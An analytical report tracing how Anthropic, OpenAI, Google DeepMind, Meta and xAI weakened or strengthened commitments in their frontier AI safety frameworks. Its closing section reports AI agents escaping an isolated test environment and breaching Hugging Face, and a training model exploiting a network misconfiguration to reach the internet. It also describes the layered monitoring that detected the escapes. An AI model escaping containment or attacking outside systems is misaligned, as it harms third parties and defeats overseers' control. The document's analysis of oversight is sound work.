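In 2023, Anthropic defined its AI Safety Levels only up to ASL-3, but promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". The company would then always know how to recognize the level above its current models. According to Obsolete's May 2025 news article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the ASL-4 definition was to include capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that show when a model is getting close to those thresholds. Anthropic was to have both ready before it trained ASL-3 models.

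Until October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, so "reaching ASL-3" meant having a model with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic then limited the term to groups of safeguards. A model could now require ASL-3 safeguards but had no level itself, and it was no longer clear what would count as reaching ASL-3. For a time, Anthropic wrote in the policy that it was still defining the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards.

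In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level of dangerous abilities in advance, in version 2.1 of its safety framework. It said that these abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining each one in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The same version added some thresholds above those that require ASL-3 safeguards.

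When Claude Opus 4 launched two months later, Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete reported that the company had never kept its promise to define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article was published, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the policy still lacked the warning sign evaluations.

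Anthropic had specified which abilities would require ASL-4, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state program develop weapons. But it left the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update", and the policy did not set out the tests in advance. Readers could therefore see what Anthropic claimed to have ruled out, but not which test results would have changed its conclusion.

Obsolete also corrected its account of how openly Anthropic had acted. Anthropic's version-history page did not explicitly flag the removal of the promise, but a redline linked from that page discussed it. In the website's entry for version 2.1, for example, Anthropic announced a commitment to reevaluate its thresholds without mentioning the commitment that this one replaced. The changelog inside the policy mentions both. "Quietly" is a fair description of the web page, but Anthropic did not hide the change.

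The new promise is weaker than the old one. A company with an ASL-3 model and no tests for the next level would have broken the 2023 promise, but under version 2.1 it only has to reconsider its thresholds and may decide to add nothing. In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped using ASLs to define protections for future models. It now uses the term only for protections it already has, because it found that listing controls in advance was too rigid.

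### Risk categories that disappeared

The December 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each from Low to Critical and could deploy a model only if every rating was Medium or below once safeguards were in place.

In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harms, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. It also argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions.

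The change loosens the framework, though it is reasonable to keep a framework for catastrophes focused on catastrophes. Under the beta, OpenAI could not have released a model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards, whereas Version 2 sets no level of persuasive ability that would stop a release. OpenAI can rewrite its usage rules more easily than its framework, and those rules mostly govern what customers do with a model rather than whether OpenAI should release it.

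OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they played no part in how it ran its preparedness work. This looks closer to a real clarification, because High was already the level that blocked deployment, and a model below High still faces no special restriction. Readers did lose some information, since a move from Low to Medium used to give early notice that a model was approaching High.

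OpenAI demoted some risks to a new list of "research categories", which it studies but for which it sets no thresholds that require safeguards. These were nuclear and radiological weapons and parts of the old autonomy category, namely a model's ability to act independently over long periods and its ability to copy itself and survive on its own. OpenAI also added sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and the undermining of safeguards, neither of which had its own category in the beta. It said the abilities on the list could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

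Anthropic had weakened its rule on self-replication six months earlier. In 2023, a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself needed ASL-3 safeguards. Since October 2024, this ability has been only a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, so a model with no other dangerous ability would no longer need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged the change and based its explanation on the risk itself. It said it had set the original threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threat, and had since concluded that these abilities did not justify ASL-3 at the levels it first had in mind.

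Anthropic was less open about its list of abilities to watch. In version 2.2, it promised to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it could not yet set a threshold. The only entry was cyber operations, which included finding new chains of software flaws and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic promised to consult experts and test for these abilities, and hoped to publish updates about every six months. It also considered persuasion but decided it was not well enough understood to include.

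Version 3.0 has no such list, and Zhu found no mention of the removal in Anthropic's account of the revision. The RSP's main table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic still covers cyberattacks in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. But the list was supposed to lead to a threshold in a later version of the RSP, and Anthropic removed it without setting one. A few months later, OpenAI's Astra met a Critical threshold in that field.

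Version 3.0 also narrowed the weapons category. The threshold in version 2.2 covered a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new one covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could guide an undergraduate through building a radiological "dirty bomb" would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

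### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research so often that it is hard to say whether the threshold has risen or fallen. Under version 2.2 of its safety framework, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher. Anthropic then had to apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

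On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced that threshold with one that applied only to models that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

A model that can do a junior researcher's job but cannot double the pace of the whole field crosses the first threshold but not the second. The change does less damage than it appears to, because version 3.0 also has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports on future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it.

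Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a major cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

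Anthropic's two descriptions of this change do not quite match. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes" to reflect what the company had meant.

In version 3.4, Anthropic made the second route harder. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

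The table applies the versions to invented rates of progress on an index of AI capabilities. It assumes that progress averaged 8 points a year in 2018–2024 and that the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI was 10. It leaves out the route through replacing staff.

| Situation | Rate without AI's help | Actual rate | Crosses 3.0? | Crosses 3.1? | Crosses 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
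| New ideas become harder to find, and AI makes up for it | 6 | 12 | No, needs 16 | Yes, needs 12 | No, needs 20 |
| Computing power grows very fast, and AI helps somewhat | 14 | 22 | Arguably, needs 16 | No, needs 28 | No, needs 28 |
| AI greatly speeds up research | 10 | 24 | Yes, needs 16 | Yes, needs 20 | Yes, needs 20 |

The change from version 3.0 to version 3.1 made the threshold easier to cross in some ways and harder in others, as the first two rows show. The change from version 3.1 to version 3.4 only made it harder. Anthropic kept the second route's old condition and added another, so some situations that used to cross the threshold by that route no longer do.

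The first row is the case that Anthropic says it wanted to exclude. The company says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and argues that if overall progress is steady or slowing, there is good reason to expect that trend to continue rather than accelerate. This is a coherent reason for the new threshold. But in that row AI is responsible for half of all progress, and progress could speed up quickly if the other obstacles eased. An AI system that can do so much research would also be valuable to a thief or a malicious insider even if the field were moving at its usual pace, and Anthropic's recommendations at this threshold include protection against both.

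The choice has direct consequences because the same threshold defines "highly capable". In the first row, Anthropic's promises to delay could have applied under version 3.1, but under version 3.4 they would not apply unless its models could also replace its research staff. Reports on Anthropic's share offering suggest that the company may soon reach the threshold.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological threshold

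In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", making it stricter in some ways and looser in others. From version 3.0 until May 2026, the threshold had covered a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19.

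To cross the threshold, a model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The model would let this team manage everything from design to release without the leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. However, the harm now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

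A model that helps an expert team work much faster on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but doesn't replace the team's specialist, would cross only the old threshold. A model that completely replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the new one. Zhu's method would count this mixed change as a weakening. Whether the revision made the threshold stricter in practice depends on which model is likelier to appear first, which is a question for biologists.

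Anthropic also specified that, when it asks whether a team would "otherwise" need a specialist, the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the weakness of Meta's "uniquely enable" test, under which small improvements across successive models could replace the specialist without any single model crossing the threshold.

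## Which promises to notify governments, publish results or consult outsiders were dropped?

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer runs the tests and interprets the results. They can more easily check whether the developer kept a promise to inform or involve them. Anyone can look for a report the developer promised to publish, and a government agency knows whether it received a promised notice. Outsiders also need published test results to judge whether a developer applied its own thresholds correctly.

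A promise loses this advantage when "will" becomes "may", because the developer can then stay silent without breaking it. The table shows how three developers changed eight promises of this kind.

| Promise | Earlier version | Later version | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: law enforcement | February 2025 draft: notify "immediately" | August 2025: "may notify" | Made optional |
| Anthropic: US government | Version 2.2: "will notify" if a model needs more than baseline protection | Version 3.0: no such promise | Removed |
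| OpenAI: outside researchers and governments | Beta: "continue to enable" their access | Version 2: third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Made optional |
| xAI: tests of safeguards | February 2025 draft: external red-teaming | August 2025: no such promise of outside testing | Replaced with a weaker promise |
| Anthropic: security audits | Version 2.2: plans for three kinds of independent check | Compliance framework: a general statement about testing and review | Moved |
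| Anthropic: expert advice | Version 2.2: "will solicit" it for assessments | Version 3.0: "will usually" seek it on Risk Reports | Weakened, but better timed |
| Anthropic: reports of noncompliance | Version 2.2: "will" periodically release information | Version 3.0: "may provide public notice" of serious cases | Made optional |
| Anthropic: test results | Version 2.2: summaries when it deploys a model | Version 3.0: a Risk Report every three to six months | Replaced |

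### Notifying the authorities

When xAI changed "immediately" to "may notify", it lowered the promise from the first level of Zhu's scale to the third and removed the deadline. The company could wait a week before calling the police, or never call them, and still follow its framework. The February document was a draft, so xAI could reply that it had never adopted the stricter wording. Zhu found no published explanation of the revision.

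In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the ASL-2 standard, then the baseline for all its models. It did not name the agency, set a deadline or specify what the notice would contain, so a brief message months later might have been enough. But the promise was firm and applied however good Anthropic's safeguards were. It became relevant soon afterward, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

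Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0. The closest thing to a replacement is a promise about models that could help expert teams create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying ways this could happen, recommend how to detect and respond to them, and share this work with policymakers. Officials could learn a lot about biological threats without learning that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

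Anthropic also dropped two looser statements. It had written that it would "likely" share details of its evaluations with a US government entity if it did not release a model publicly. It had also planned to share its confidential lists of worrying weapons-related abilities with organizations such as government AI safety institutes.

The notice could have moved to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the companion document it uses to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's summary of that document on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, says it covers the response to safety incidents but does not mention telling a government that a model needs stronger protection. Officials receive an incident report after something has gone wrong, whereas the old notice would have told them about a dangerous ability before anyone misused it. The law now requires some reports to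 authorities, but that does not restore Anthropic's own promise.

Anthropic's public reports partly make up for the loss. The company must publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Officials can read this discussion, but Anthropic does not promise to give them the parts it withholds from the public. The US government probably hears about many of the models anyway, since Anthropic works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on independent testing, but Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists external evaluations among the techniques the company "may employ".

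Other developers had less to withdraw. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, listed promises to notify governments at only two, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It did not count xAI's draft promise about law enforcement. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it "aims to share information" with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk that the company has not mitigated. This is weaker than Anthropic's old promise because "aims to" is on the second level of Zhu's scale, and because Google DeepMind's promise does not apply to a model whose safeguards the company considers adequate.

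OpenAI had no such promise on the list. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic had removed a similar commitment five months earlier.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This may help them fix problems faster, but it doesn't inform governments, and the Future of Life Institute found the details of how the agreement works unclear.

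### Outside testing and security audits

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Zhu found only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation in version 2, and because of that clause reclassified the promise from removed to weakened. OpenAI's changelog did not mention the change.

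OpenAI still works with outside testers, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed "strong external testing" among the company's good practices. But if testers lost their access because OpenAI was in a hurry to release a model, the company could say that it had used the discretion version 2 gives it. Under the beta, the testers could have pointed to a broken promise.

xAI's change concerned tests of its safeguards. In the February 2025 draft, it committed to having external red teams test them. Zhu counts the corresponding August promise as a weakening because of a change in who does the work. Outside testers are especially useful here, since the people who build a safeguard may overlook the same weaknesses when they test it.

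Two days after publishing the August version, xAI replaced the file without changing its date. It removed only "AISI", an abbreviation used for government AI safety institutes, from a list of organizations that it said had helped identify the topics its biological weapons filter should cover. Zhu classed the edit as immaterial, and the sentence describes past work rather than making a promise. But the edit removed a claim that readers could have checked by asking the institute.

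Anthropic's security audits are harder to classify. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would develop plans to audit the security program protecting its model weights. It expected these plans to include:

- independent validation of its threat models and risk assessments
- an audit of a sample of its security controls, to see whether they worked in practice
- regular, broad tests by independent experts with a strong reputation for breaking into systems

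Zhu traced this passage to the Frontier Compliance Framework, where Anthropic says that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The framework also mentions penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, and third-party risk assessments. On Zhu's scale, the new wording is firmer because it describes a standing practice, whereas Anthropic had previously only "expected" its plans to include the audits. But the content is vaguer, because a consultant who briefly reviewed the controls could satisfy the promise of independent review even if nobody outside the company had examined its threat models.

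The compliance framework's wording dates from July 2026, five months after version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so readers cannot check whether the audit promise moved there in February or disappeared for a while. Anthropic also says that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that it makes the resulting documents available on its website, which gives outsiders some other evidence.

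Anthropic made its promise to seek expert advice less firm but improved the timing. Version 2.2 committed the company to consulting outside experts while it developed and carried out its assessments, but left consultation before final decisions optional, using the word "may". Under version 3.0, the company "will usually" seek outside feedback on a draft Risk Report, and any feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve the report.

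### What developers promise to publish

Zhu counted 47 material changes to promises about disclosure and 20 to promises about outside involvement across twelve revisions. Both counts include promises that developers tightened or added, so they don't measure how many promises developers weakened.

Anthropic mostly replaced one kind of publication with another. Under version 2.2, it published summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, and expected to post updates at least every 6 to 12 months. Under version 3.0, it publishes a full Risk Report, with redactions, every 3 to 6 months. The report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. It must cover the public models and any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

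When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it must discuss how the model changes the analysis only if it considers the model significantly more capable than those already covered. A reader who disagrees with that judgment may have to wait up to six months for the full assessment.

Anthropic weakened one publication promise without adding an equivalent replacement. In version 2.2, it promised to periodically release information on internal reports of potential noncompliance with the policy. In version 3.0, it promises its board quarterly updates on such reports, but says only that it "may provide public notice" when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Risk Reports must still disclose noteworthy departures from the safety measures described in the previous Risk Report. But the public might never find out if, for example, an employee showed that an executive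 had skipped a required review.

Much of what developers publish does not depend on their frameworks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed seven OpenAI reports on malicious uses of its models since February 2024, one comparable report each from Anthropic and Google, and none from xAI. These reports describe misuse the companies caught, such as influence campaigns. They are useful, but they don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer that never promised them could stop publishing them without revising its framework.

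### Anthropic's two outside reviews

Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its RSP. Version 3.0 left the wording of this promise almost unchanged and added a second kind of review, in which outsiders assess the substance of a Risk Report.

| | Annual procedural review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
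| What the reviewer assesses | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Whether the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions hold up |
| When Anthropic must arrange it | About once a year | When the report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted" |
| What the policy says about publication | Nothing specific | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days |

The new review covers whether a Risk Report is right, while the procedural reviewer would only check steps such as whether Anthropic sent the report to its board. Anthropic set demanding rules for the new review. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic selects them in consultation with its board and its Long-Term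 Benefit Trust.

However, Anthropic rarely has to arrange this review, because a report must meet both conditions. If the company blacks out most of the biology section of a Risk Report, but none of the models covered could double the pace of AI progress, the policy does not require an outside review, even if the public cannot judge the biological risk. It also does not require one for a nearly complete report on a model that could double that pace. Anthropic's later changes to the definition of "highly capable" can therefore also change when the policy requires an outside review.

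Anthropic describes the review more broadly elsewhere. In the main table of version 3.0, it writes that Risk Reports on automated research will be "subject to external review", without mentioning redactions. According to a footnote, however, this column only summarizes commitments made in other parts of the policy, so the narrower rule applies. Anthropic's Transparency Hub calls Risk Reports "subject to review by independent external parties" without stating the conditions, so a reader of that page could easily conclude that every report is externally reviewed.

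The conditions make some sense, because when Anthropic publishes nearly everything, any researcher can review the report without special access. Anthropic also says that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this kind of review, and that it is working toward having its reports reviewed more widely. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them. Until then, they write, the company will in effect be assessing its own work.

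### Reasons for discretion

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build it. Anthropic also lists legal restrictions such as export controls, trade secrets and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports, and says the list is not complete. Outside testers could also leak what they learn. Anthropic says it gives external evaluators access through its programming interface, with settings that prevent the storage of content where possible.

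These are reasons to limit what a developer reveals and to whom, but they do little to justify making disclosure optional. In version 2.2, Anthropic kept sensitive details from the public and still promised to notify the government. Its rules for external reviewers also show that outsiders can see confidential material without publishing it. OpenAI could similarly promise outside testing of every model above a threshold and still choose the tester and restrict what the tester publishes.

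A better argument for discretion is that a fixed promise can work badly in a case nobody foresaw. A company that must call the police immediately might report innocent users before checking the evidence, and a government agency might lack the staff to test a particular model. But a developer could write exceptions for these cases, such as a day to verify a threat or permission to use a different tester, whereas the word "may" also lets the company tell no one just because it prefers not to.

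## Where have developers made their frameworks stricter?

Developers have also given up some of their discretion. A revision makes a framework stricter if the developer must now do something that was previously optional. By that test, some short additions change a framework more than some long ones do.

### Google DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1

In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced three additions in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It expanded its treatment of misalignment to include models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. It also extended its safety case reviews to some models it uses only internally.

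The change to internal use has the clearest effect. Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case before launching a model that had reached a relevant threshold. The earlier rule did not require a safety case for internal use, even though a company can run thousands of copies of an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. Since version 3.0 of its framework, the reviews also cover large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research thresholds.

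In the same revision, Google DeepMind promised safety cases in more situations but stopped promising to update them through red-teaming, saying only that it might. Zhu counted seven strengthened commitments and eight additions in version 3.0, against 17 commitments that Google DeepMind weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026. Zhu traced 39 commitments from version 3.0 and found that the company had strengthened 10, weakened 6 and left 23 materially unchanged. The company also added 11 new commitments. Only one revision in the study, a small one by xAI, had a lower share of weakenings. The six weakenings could still matter more than the ten strengthenings if they were more important, and Zhu's paper gives only the totals for this revision. The coding sheet released with the paper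 quotes the old and new text of each change, so readers can judge how important each one is.

Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic introduced "nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation" in its Frontier Compliance Framework in March 2026, according to a changelog that Zhu reproduces. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework, its companion document on legal duties published in May 2026. OpenAI has agreed there to assess and mitigate a risk close to the one it dropped, but it has not restored persuasion as a reason to block a release under the Preparedness Framework.

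### Meta's 57 new commitments

Meta added more commitments in one revision than any other developer. Zhu traced 49 commitments from version 1.1 and found 57 new ones in version 2, so the total roughly doubled. Those 57 are a third of all additions in the twelve revisions Zhu traced. Meta also strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened 11.

The total of 57 additions is a poor measure of how much more Meta has to do, because Zhu counts loose promises as well as firm ones. A sentence saying that Meta may consult experts would count as much as a promise to withhold a dangerous model. Zhu's paper does not break the additions down by subject or strength.

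Meta's rule for high-risk models is easier to assess, because Zhu quotes both versions. The rule changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which loosened the consequence of a high rating. But the new version also requires Meta to define, implement and validate its mitigations before deployment. If a model tests as high-risk before mitigations, Meta will not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations are "sufficiently robust to adversarial attacks" to bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

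Suppose Meta adds a filter to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The passage Zhu quotes from version 1.1 requires mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate but does not specify what evidence Meta needs, so Meta could have tested the filter with ordinary questions and decided that it worked. Version 2 also requires evidence that the filter holds up against people trying to defeat it. This is stricter, although the quoted rule leaves Meta to judge whether the evidence is strong.

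### The thresholds Anthropic added in 2025

In version 2.1 of its RSP, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also separated its thresholds for AI research into two levels, one for models that could do a junior researcher's job and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the growth in capabilities that comes from computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic gave more detail on the safeguards each level required.

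Anthropic therefore had more to rule out before it could release a model under its existing protections. When it launched Claude Opus 4 two months later, it had to decide whether the model could help a state weapons program as well as whether it could help an amateur.

These thresholds lasted less than 11 months. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the one for state programs with a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and kept only one level for AI research. Williams and Freund point out that the remaining level corresponds to the higher of the two old levels. Anthropic also stopped promising the written case on misalignment that the lower level had required.

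### What Anthropic must put in a Risk Report

By Zhu's count, Anthropic strengthened four existing commitments and added 26 in version 3.0 of its safety framework. The most prominent additions were two kinds of document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The Risk Report had a forerunner, a Safeguards Report from May 2025 that Anthropic says it found useful both internally and for explaining risks to the public. Under Anthropic's rules for the contents of the new reports, the company must:

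- assess the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards
- say whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds in its industry-wide recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends there
- acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small
- review earlier decisions to deploy certain models internally between reports, and say whether they still look reasonable

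Anthropic refuses to commit to its industry-wide recommendations, but it partly makes up for this by having to publish a comparison of its own safeguards with them. For example, it recommends that a developer whose models reach the AI research threshold have security roughly equivalent to Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. If Anthropic reached the threshold with weaker security, it could continue, but it would have to assess the shortfall in a Risk Report. Its older policy made a stronger promise about its own safeguards but didn't require it to publish this kind of comparison.

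Once Anthropic has described its safeguards in a Risk Report, it must also disclose noteworthy departures from them and make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

Anthropic must also share the final, unredacted report with its regular-clearance staff, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. The check is modest because an employee who notices a misleading redaction still has to challenge their employer.

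Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's Risk Reports a meaningful step forward, particularly because the reports cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed. They wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier AI company did this in a structured way. They also note that California and the EU Code already expect developers to give regulators similar information, so some of the work was not entirely optional. The main gain for the public is that Anthropic publishes the reports.

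### How a Roadmap goal differs from a commitment

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals for improving Anthropic's security, alignment work, safeguards and policy proposals. Anthropic must maintain the list, publish a redacted version, report whether it has met each goal and set new goals when it meets the old ones. But it has not promised to meet the goals, and it may change them, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it cannot reach it.

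On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals. It had launched its "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers, and it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them.

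If Anthropic had failed to launch the projects, it would have had to disclose this in a Risk Report and might have been embarrassed, but it could still have trained and released new models. Under version 2.2, it would have had to pause training of comparable models if it lacked the required ASL-3 security.

Both of the achieved goals also call for work rather than results. Anthropic could launch several research projects that all fail, and the public cannot easily judge an internal report. Another goal is harder to meet by effort alone. Anthropic wants to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting them.

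The RSP's wording can make these goals look firmer than they are. In the main table of version 3.0, Anthropic writes that at the AI research threshold it will "resource and complete" significant moonshot projects. Taken alone, this wording belongs on the top level of Zhu's scale. But that part of the table is only a summary, and the projects are goals in the Roadmap. Williams and Freund interpret the wording as a promise to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals.

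The case for the Roadmap is that some of Anthropic's older commitments were firm but vague. For example, Anthropic promised ASL-4 safeguards but never defined them. Williams and Freund argue that concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. They also suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals. This would be a sensible compromise, because a company can commit to funding a research project even if it can't guarantee the result.

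### The Trust and Anthropic's staff

In version 3.2 of its safety framework, from April 2026, Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board of directors. Anthropic previously only had to consult the Trust about the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but now needs the Trust's approval to appoint them.

The Trust may also request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic does not say in its summary of the change whether it must grant such a request, so this power may be weaker than the power to approve reviewers. It could still lead to earlier reviews. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require external review under version 3.0, although it was running pilots. Without the new power, the first review outside those pilots might not have happened until Anthropic heavily redacted a report covering a "highly capable" model.

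Version 3.2 also formalized a requirement that Anthropic brief the Trust regularly. The Trust needs these briefings to know when a review would be useful.

In February 2026, Anthropic internally released an update to its policy on reporting noncompliance with the RSP, and it published the update in March. The update expanded the channels for reports and let employees ask informally about potential violations. For example, an engineer who suspects that a team skipped a required test can now ask whether this violates the RSP without making a formal accusation.

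Version 3.0 of the RSP requires Anthropic to give employees more than one recipient for formal reports, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation. Employees now have more ways to raise a problem inside the company, although Anthropic has made it optional to tell the public about a serious one.

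### What OpenAI promised after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since announced new restrictions on its training, more than any other change in this section imposes, but mostly in blog posts and briefings.

Early in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI was partly applying an existing rule before it was sure the rule applied. It also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to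 evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment. This goes beyond the framework, which leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, but the promise covers only one model and one kind of risk.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was strengthening monitoring throughout development, applying alignment and security safeguards earlier, and toughening safeguards for scaling up post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also restricting network access and permissions across its research systems.

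These changes immediately led OpenAI to pause two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on models it was preparing for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Constantin reported that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

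By October, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding tool Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One layer of the system looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review the whole record before the system alerts a person.

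OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring in place. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The test was favorable because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. An incident in September was a better test. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post.

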